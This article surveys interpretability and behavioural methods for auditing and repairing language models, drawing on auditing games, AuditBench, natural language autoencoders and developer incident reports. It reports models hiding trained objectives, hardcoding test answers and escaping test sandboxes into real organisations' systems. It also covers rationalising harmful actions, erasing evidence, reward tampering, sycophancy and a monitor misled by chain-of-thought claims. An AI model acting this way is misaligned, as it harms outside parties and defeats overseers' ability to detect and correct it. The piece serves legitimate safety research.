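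The researchers planted the objective in two stages. First they trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from silly, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, to harmful, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so, which taught it to exploit the known errors of whatever was grading it.

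Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This access seems to have helped, but the result does not show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the data. Marks, who led the study, later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks up text by its meaning, had been a good way to solve the game. An investigator who searched the training data for "reward model" could find the fictional paper without examining the model's activations. Marks concluded that tasks where interpretability beats other methods are rarer than he had realised.

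A follow-up that replaced the human teams with AI agents added to this doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a complicated search engine for the incriminating text.

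Four teams are also too few to measure anything precisely, and human teams can't repeat the same audit. Later researchers mostly used AI investigators, which can repeat an audit hundreds of times.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally.

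The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, half by having them imitate evasive answers and half with a tougher method that also penalised confessions.

An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time, running 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

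| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

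The three best tools make a model produce text outside its usual role, which may reveal behaviour it has learned to hide. For example, when the model that praised Anthropic researchers was made to write the user's next message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this favouritism.

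Most of the gain came from the helper, a second model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the same three tools did no better than chat alone, at about 35%, and the investigator often ignored them or used them badly. A tool's success therefore depends heavily on how much engineering goes into it, and white-box tools might also improve with more work. Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the autoencoder's output several times to make it usable.

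White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from conversations, and after the tougher training they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

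Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. An investigator that could only chat with the model uncovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, asking about AI policy after the autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could write the start of the model's answers with a second model's help.

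An accurate reading of the internals did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its program. The autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An experienced engineer might have done better with the same evidence, so the experiment may understate how useful white-box tools are to experts.

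It may also overstate how well every tool would work in a real audit, because allowing ten guesses is generous. A developer would have to check all ten, with nobody to identify the right one. The narrow training that planted each behaviour may also have left unusually clear traces.

On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and received the tougher training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If future deceptive models resemble these, black-box tools could lose their advantage without white-box tools doing any better. *AuditBench* also cites another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests.

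### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model under study receives an activation, h, and writes a description of it, z. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both copies together to reduce the average squared error:

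‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't reconstruct it and the error grows. By the end of training, the autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30 to 40% after initial training on text summaries.

Accurate reconstruction does not prove that a description is true, because the two copies might develop a private code in which, for example, word order carries information that a human reader would miss. To test this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the descriptions' plain meaning.

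The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a hungry animal, the description mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

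The descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the model's input. Their general themes are more reliable, as are statements that recur across several neighbouring words. Anthropic's researchers therefore use the tool to get ideas, which they try to confirm by other means.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that the cause was training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. They searched the training data and found such examples.

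Here the internal analysis helped engineers find a fault in the data that they could then correct. But this was a case study without a control group. An engineer who saw only the model's Russian answers might also have searched the training data for English questions with Russian answers.

In another case, the descriptions helped to distinguish between two explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer, rather than planning to deceive. Ideas about deception appeared only as it wrote the result. A second white-box method, which traces how features affect an answer, also showed the model relying more on its own earlier calculation than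 on the calculator.

The tool has also provided evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations the company examined. The researchers could not observe the model's beliefs directly, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but 26% should not be read as the exact rate at which the model suspected a test.

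### The auditing game played again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave AI investigators a version of the 2025 auditing game. To succeed, an investigator had to discover that the model's odd behaviour came from its knowledge of the reward models' biases. Without access to the training data, investigators succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

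This is the best controlled evidence that a white-box tool can help with diagnosis. The tool helped investigators connect an odd habit they had already found in the model, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, to its cause. It did not help them find many more of these habits.

The autoencoder's advantage depended on which data the investigators could search. When they had only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer quickly by searching, and the autoencoder added nothing. When they had all the training data, they did worse because they concentrated on the later stages and often missed the documents, and the autoencoder helped. A developer can search its own data, so it might get some of the same benefit by telling investigators to search all of it. The autoencoder would be more valuable where the cause is rare in the data or comes from a combination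 of many ordinary examples.

Two choices may have made the result look better than it would in a real audit. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the layer (processing stage) where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, and someone investigating an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules gave it too little weight. They made a reasonable check of the new rules against their own judgement on 22 reports, but the change could only raise white-box tools' scores.

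A success rate of 13% might still be useful to a developer that can repeat the audit. If the audits were independent, ten would have a 75% chance of finding the cause at least once, compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%. The developer would then have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

The amount of computation required is a bigger obstacle to routine use. The tool generates hundreds of tokens (words or word-pieces) for every activation it describes. If each description took 300 tokens, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring of models during training.

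### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new reading tool of 2026, the Jacobian lens, needs no second model to write descriptions. It estimates which words an activation makes the model inclined to produce, either now or later in the text. The published code, *jacobian-lens*, defines it as

lens(h) = unembed(J × h)

Here h is an activation at some layer, and J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the model's final layer. "Unembed" is the model's last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The result is a list of these ranked by score. If a model were planning to rhyme with "rabbit", "rabbit" might rank highly before the model wrote the line.

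J is an average over many texts, so the lens can be wrong about a text in which the activation has an unusual effect. The list also shows only what the model is likely to put into words, which is a limited part of what it computes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, compares the representations a model can put into words to a "global workspace", the small share of mental activity that a person can report and reason with. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes an experiment that supports the distinction between these representations and automatic processing. When the researchers interfered with a model's representation of the fact that a text was in Spanish, they disrupted its ability to report that fact and reason with it, but not its automatic processing of the language.

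The experiment suggests that the lens identifies representations with a specific role, because an accidental pattern would be unlikely to affect one ability and spare the other. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also concludes that the method has found something significant and helps researchers make models safer, but warns against giving too much weight to explanations proposed after the results were known.

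An independent programmer has rebuilt the lens for *JLence*, a project that runs it on four small open models on an Apple computer. The programmer's estimate of J was within about 1 to 2% of a separate calculation, which is good evidence that the code computes the right quantity. A comparison like *AuditBench* would be needed to show whether an investigator with the lens finds more faults than one who only talks to the model.

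### Emergent misalignment and its cure

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers can use emergent misalignment to compare repairs because they have both an internal explanation of the fault and several ways to fix it.

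*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) traced emergent misalignment to features for "misaligned personas", especially one for a toxic persona. Turning these features up made models more misaligned, and turning them down made models less so. The features therefore appear to help cause the behaviour.

The researchers then reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on a small amount of harmless data, even when that data had nothing to do with alignment. The repair did not depend on the internal finding, since an engineer who did not know about the toxic persona could have got the same result with the same data.

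The feature was more useful as a warning. It distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes indicated that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. A developer could check the feature during training and stop early, and could check it again after a repair to see whether the persona had faded or the model had only stopped misbehaving on the test questions.

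Later work shows that researchers can also use the features to repair a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on four open models. The researchers raised misalignment in healthy models to as much as 62% by steering a single feature, and they also brought misaligned models back to near their normal rates of misalignment. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the features, they found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This extends the diagnosis from the narrow bad training to the text from which the model first learned such characters.

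*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence about the direction of cause and effect. It identifies the persona's part of the activations before any model receives bad training. The pattern therefore existed before the misalignment, whereas a pattern found only in a misaligned model might be a result of it. The paper also compares its interventions with random ones of the same size, because a large enough disturbance in any direction can change a network's behaviour.

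Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, are a related method for monitoring and repair. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait such as sycophancy, then to show its opposite. The average difference between the activations is the persona vector for that trait. Researchers can steer against this vector after training, or use it to find training examples likely to strengthen the trait. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the model less toward the trait, and remove it afterwards. For these repairs, researchers need access to the model's activations but don't need to know why it has the trait.

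By contrast, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) described a repair that changed the content of the model's training. Engineers can make that kind of repair without knowing which features it affects.

In an older experiment, Marks and others studied a classifier that judged people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used a white-box method, based on sparse autoencoder features, to remove the influence of gender without any training examples that separated gender from profession. Researchers later found that a simple baseline, deleting gendered words, also did well. Marks became less confident in the white-box approach, but he still thinks it could work for unwanted cues that are harder to delete.

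### Ten faults and no explanation required

The broadest evidence on repair comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and vulnerability to jailbreaks, mostly in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. The agents read earlier research, proposed a repair, retrained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked how its scores changed. They shared results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

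The agents' score was the share of the remaining gap that a repair closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model scored 40% on an honesty test and retraining raised this to 55%, the repair closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents had three to five tests for each fault, and a repair earned no credit unless it improved the score on every one. Chen and colleagues also rejected repairs that significantly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

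For all ten faults, the top repair improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But many repairs left much of the fault in place. The best repair for sycophancy in the main experiment closed only 26% of the gap. Petri, the automated auditor, also tested the models in longer conversations, where a lower score is safer. The score for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document, for example) fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

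Most of the repairs did not depend on any finding about the model's internals. Agents could use any kind of intervention, but they mostly chose retraining. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The main exception was jailbreaks, where the agents combined retraining with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had identified this direction in 2024. The success of these repairs does not show how much the edits contributed.

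The agents' preference for retraining is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. They tended to choose whichever method was most common in the published research on a fault, so they may have neglected white-box repairs because few people had written about them.

The study also shows that a behavioural repair can teach a model to pass one test without removing the underlying fault. When agents could see their score on only one test for prompt injection, their best repair closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same repair closed 2% of the gap on a second test for the fault and made the model worse on a third. Adding more kinds of test solved much of this problem, again without looking inside the model.

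In a separate experiment closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a model that scored 65% on alignment, using roughly 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, scored 72%. The score covers only the ten chosen faults, so the gap between the repaired and released models could be much wider on others.

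Such repairs are also becoming cheap. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chip it uses to train models. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour to propose repairs for seven of the faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, if a company can search for a repair this cheaply, it has less commercial reason to pay for an explanation of the fault.

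### Why diagnosis and repair need different things

The agents did not need an explanation because they had a score to improve. Once developers can measure a fault, they can try hundreds of retraining methods and keep the best. An explanation might shorten the search, but it would save little if the search already takes little time and compute.

Diagnosis is harder to automate this way, since an investigator first has to think of the right cause. White-box tools can suggest causes nobody had considered, such as a model representing an English speaker as Russian. Even a tool that is often wrong can be useful for diagnosis if its suggestions are easy to check. A wrong suggestion wastes an hour of an engineer's time, whereas an unreliable repair could harm customers.

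A good diagnosis may also save money when a fault recurs. Suppose a developer can suppress language switching for $100,000 in each new model, or spend $250,000 once to find and correct the faulty training examples. The one-time correction becomes cheaper overall with the third model. Companies that release models frequently and reuse their training data would have a reason to pay for diagnosis, but they would choose white-box tools only if these found the cause more cheaply than a search of the data.

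Behavioural methods face a more basic difficulty when two internal causes lead to the same answers. Marks gives the example of a model that might be telling people either what it thinks is correct or what it expects them to think is correct. Both kinds of model give the right answer on every question people can check, so neither testing nor retraining on those questions can separate them. They differ only on questions where people are mistaken or can't tell, and there the developer has no reliable answers to train on. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where no available data isolates the behaviour the developer wants to change. He puts only about 35% of its value in discovering problems nobody had anticipated.

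One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often in practice if developers put as much effort into creating the right data as into interpretability. For example, developers could write questions that most people get wrong but whose answers the developers know. That would work for arithmetic and geography, but it is much less clear how to do it for research that no human can check.

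## How developers diagnosed and fixed real failures

In developers' own accounts of real failures, engineers mostly found the causes in training data, prompts and ordinary software, without examining the model's internals. The main exceptions come from Anthropic. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, a tool for examining the model's internals pointed researchers towards the faulty training examples. To investigate its most serious incidents of 2026, however, Anthropic relied more on reading transcripts and rerunning parts of them.

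These accounts are case reports, and no second team tried different tools on the same fault. Their advantage over laboratory studies is that nobody planted the faults. The useful questions about each are how the developer noticed the fault, what evidence the developer used to locate the cause, and what the developer changed. It also matters whether the developer demonstrated the cause, ideally by removing and restoring it, or only inferred it.

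### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days from early use and user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

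OpenAI was still looking for the cause after it had fixed the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the ratings, so the cause remains an inference.

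The case fits poorly with the claim that customers' demands push developers to understand their models. Customers' ratings probably contributed to the fault, and the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released the update. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its remedies were to add one, let behavioural problems block a launch, take testers' impressions more seriously and offer some early versions to volunteers. These changes should help OpenAI notice faults, but none requires it to understand how the model works internally.

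### Grok's instructions and Claude's servers

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. According to xAI's public apology, a code update had exposed the bot to outdated instructions for 16 hours. Among other things, the instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said its engineers found the lines responsible by removing instructions and comparing the results. They then deleted the old code.

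If xAI's account is right, its engineers found a cause within days by experimenting with the prompt. They had not explained why the prompt's instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, when another model might only have become rude. The rest of the explanation is presumably in Grok's training, but xAI could stop the posts without finding it. Later that month, xAI also changed the prompt of its newer model, Grok 4, which had been searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own.

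Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the compiler that translates code for a particular chip, could exclude the most likely next word from consideration. Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The bugs also overlapped and affected different machines at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

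Engineers corrected the routing, reversed the faulty configuration and replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one. They could also reproduce the compiler bug, which makes this the most convincing of the three diagnoses from 2025. Nothing was wrong with Claude's weights, so even a complete explanation of its network would not have revealed the cause.

The stray Thai characters and Opus 4.6's Russian answers look like similar faults to a customer. But the Thai characters came from a server problem and the Russian answers came from training data, so the fix for one would not have worked on the other. Developers therefore have a practical reason to pay for diagnosis, though they often don't need interpretability to diagnose a fault.

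### Faults that Anthropic caught in training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several faults that customers never saw. In February 2026, staff were training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. They noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic attributed the notes to other training tasks that did mention a reviewer. It discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version without these habits, and changed the tasks.

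After a rollback alone, the model might have learned the same habits again. Anthropic changed the tasks because it had diagnosed them as the cause, although it inferred this from the model's behaviour and the contents of the tasks.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Engineers traced this to misconfigured software. In April the company froze all changes to its main training environments (the tasks and reward rules used in reinforcement learning) for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

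Anthropic then tested whether flawed training environments could cause serious misbehaviour. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

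Unlike OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, this work includes a controlled experiment on a suspected cause. The experiment, which did not depend on interpretability, shows that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to do harm in pursuit of a task. It is weaker evidence about any particular incident, because the researchers deliberately concentrated flaws that the company normally tries to remove.

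Anthropic has also given up product work for this sort of repair. Around April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It did this mainly to harden its systems against attackers and its own increasingly capable agents. The engineers it moved numbered nearly four times the outside estimate of its full-time technical safety staff in 2025, although the transfer was temporary and the company had grown.

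### The July 2026 incidents and their first explanation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. It reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI moved to contain the agents, paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. A pause gives engineers time to strengthen controls, but it does not remove the cause of the agents' behaviour.

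The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

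Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been following instructions that described a simulation, and the newest of the three had stopped once it recognised its target was real. This explanation relied heavily on the models' chains of thought.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Six weeks later, Anthropic published a longer assessment that partly reversed this conclusion. Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It now found two forms of misalignment: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

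The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose actions affected 15 outside systems. Its chain of thought repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly treated only about 1% of it that way. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the lengthy run had changed how it interpreted it.

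To look for influences on the model's decisions, the researchers cut transcripts off at chosen points, edited them and had the model continue many times. In one experiment, they added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Telling it plainly that it was on the live internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

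A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Researchers suspect that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to keep going. They saw the same pattern in the two other incidents they studied closely.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to being told it lacked permission than to evidence that its target was real. It had already written that the target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When given further evidence that the company was real, it acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% of unmodified reruns. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless browsing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

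The experiments also removed one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism. When researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If the chance of stopping had been the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

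Rerunning transcripts is a black-box method, but it can show whether specific information makes a harmful action more or less likely. It also suggested practical fixes. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to quit a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun shortly after its target became unavailable.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more emphasis on the faulty test setup and says the cause was not a model deciding to break out. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The open connection let the models reach real systems, and the reruns help explain what they did there, so engineers had two faults to repair.

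### What the models' internals added

Anthropic applied two white-box tools to the transcripts. The natural language autoencoder describes activations in sentences, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. If an activation is close to the average before "perhaps", for example, the model may be representing doubt even while it writes something confident.

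The template lens showed activations associated with uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in similar control text. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though none of the surrounding text expressed that view.

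The researchers also looked for rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to questions about what it was doing. They found a stable sign of it in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. In one description, the model was building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so the description may only have summarised the text.

The sign appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is useful, but it may have involved very few answers. The model said it would stop, and did not then continue the task, in only 15 of the answers to that question. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 15 would contain no examples about half the time.

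Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the models' statements differed from their internal states. It trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The investigation found both to be misleading, but researchers know some of the ways in which text misleads. They are less sure how to interpret a description of activations, which may itself contain invented details.

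The reruns could not settle whether the model sincerely mistook the internet for a simulation or represented the truth internally and argued itself out of it, because a model may write and do the same things in either case. The white-box tools addressed that question. The answer could affect the fix, since a sincerely mistaken model needs training to judge evidence better, while the other kind needs training to stop making excuses. Anthropic's main fix was broader training on respecting limits, which might help in both cases, so the company could proceed without knowing which kind of model it had.

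### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning but did not find a single root cause. Mild versions appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes for recent models. For example, a model might decide that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the rewards were not reinforcing the behavior.

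A more specific clue came from tasks on simulated websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by noting, correctly, that the website was not real. Anthropic thinks that models trained so heavily in simulations may lean towards assuming a situation is not real whenever they are uncertain. This is plausible, but the company has not tested it by training a similar model with fewer simulations.

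Researchers tested a fix for biased reasoning in Mythos 5. They took a version from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider range of alignment tasks, including impossible ones that rewarded it only for accepting failure. They then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the version with more alignment tasks. The extra tasks therefore roughly doubled the improvement, but the experiment did not show how the fault had arisen.

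Newer models also did better in a simulation of the original incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true. Their remaining failures may therefore be less worrying than they appear from the percentages, or the simulation may be too obvious to show what they would do in the real world.

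### Monitors, boundaries and the October report

Most of Anthropic's immediate fixes changed the systems around its models. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It isolated its riskier internal tests more strongly. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often try other routes when a task is impossible. It now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the claim turns out to be false.

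The investigation also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written claim that the systems were simulated. When researchers hid the chain of thought from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor had caught the internal research model's incident largely because that model's chain of thought described the harm it had caused, so hiding it would make the monitor more likely to miss incidents like that one. A monitor that reads activations might avoid both problems, but for now Anthropic has added another classifier with instructions aimed at this kind of incident.

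Anthropic's product safeguards seem to include white-box tools. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, but testers had switched these safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic also mentions the classifiers' "probe classifier scores", which suggests that they use probes on activations. A probe used this way is a patch based on the model's internals.

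In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. In one example, which Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description.

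Ghaffary reports that Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access while it tests models during training. The company's interpretability team helps investigate such incidents, but the restriction should prevent many repeats whatever the team finds about the cause.

### System cards and release decisions

Anthropic's system cards now routinely include interpretability evidence, but the known cases suggest that this evidence supplements behavioural tests and does not decide releases. White-box analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model's perfect score on some alignment tests depended partly on its awareness of being tested. Anthropic still released the model after this important correction to the behavioural result.

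Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The report lists seven kinds of support for this last claim, including the model's unreliability on complex tasks, exercises with deliberately misaligned models and "exploratory interpretability investigations". The interpretability section takes up about one page of more than a hundred. A section that short could still contain a decisive result, but the word "exploratory" suggests that the findings were more modest.

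Upstox, a financial news site, quotes a similar passage about tests that Opus 4.6 recognised as tests. In it, Anthropic draws reassurance from its "complementary use of interpretability tools" as well as from better testing and from observing the model's behaviour in pilot use.

White-box evidence can also make a behavioural finding more worrying. Claw Times, a less established source, reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview erased evidence of forbidden actions. According to its account of the model's system card, Anthropic found that internal features associated with concealment and avoiding detection were active at the time. The transcripts had already revealed the misconduct, but the active features made an innocent explanation, such as a clumsy attempt to tidy up files, less likely.

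The best-documented release decision is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with early alignment tasks of the kind that later reduced biased reasoning and one trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic expected customers to agree. There was also weak evidence that the alignment tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without the tasks.

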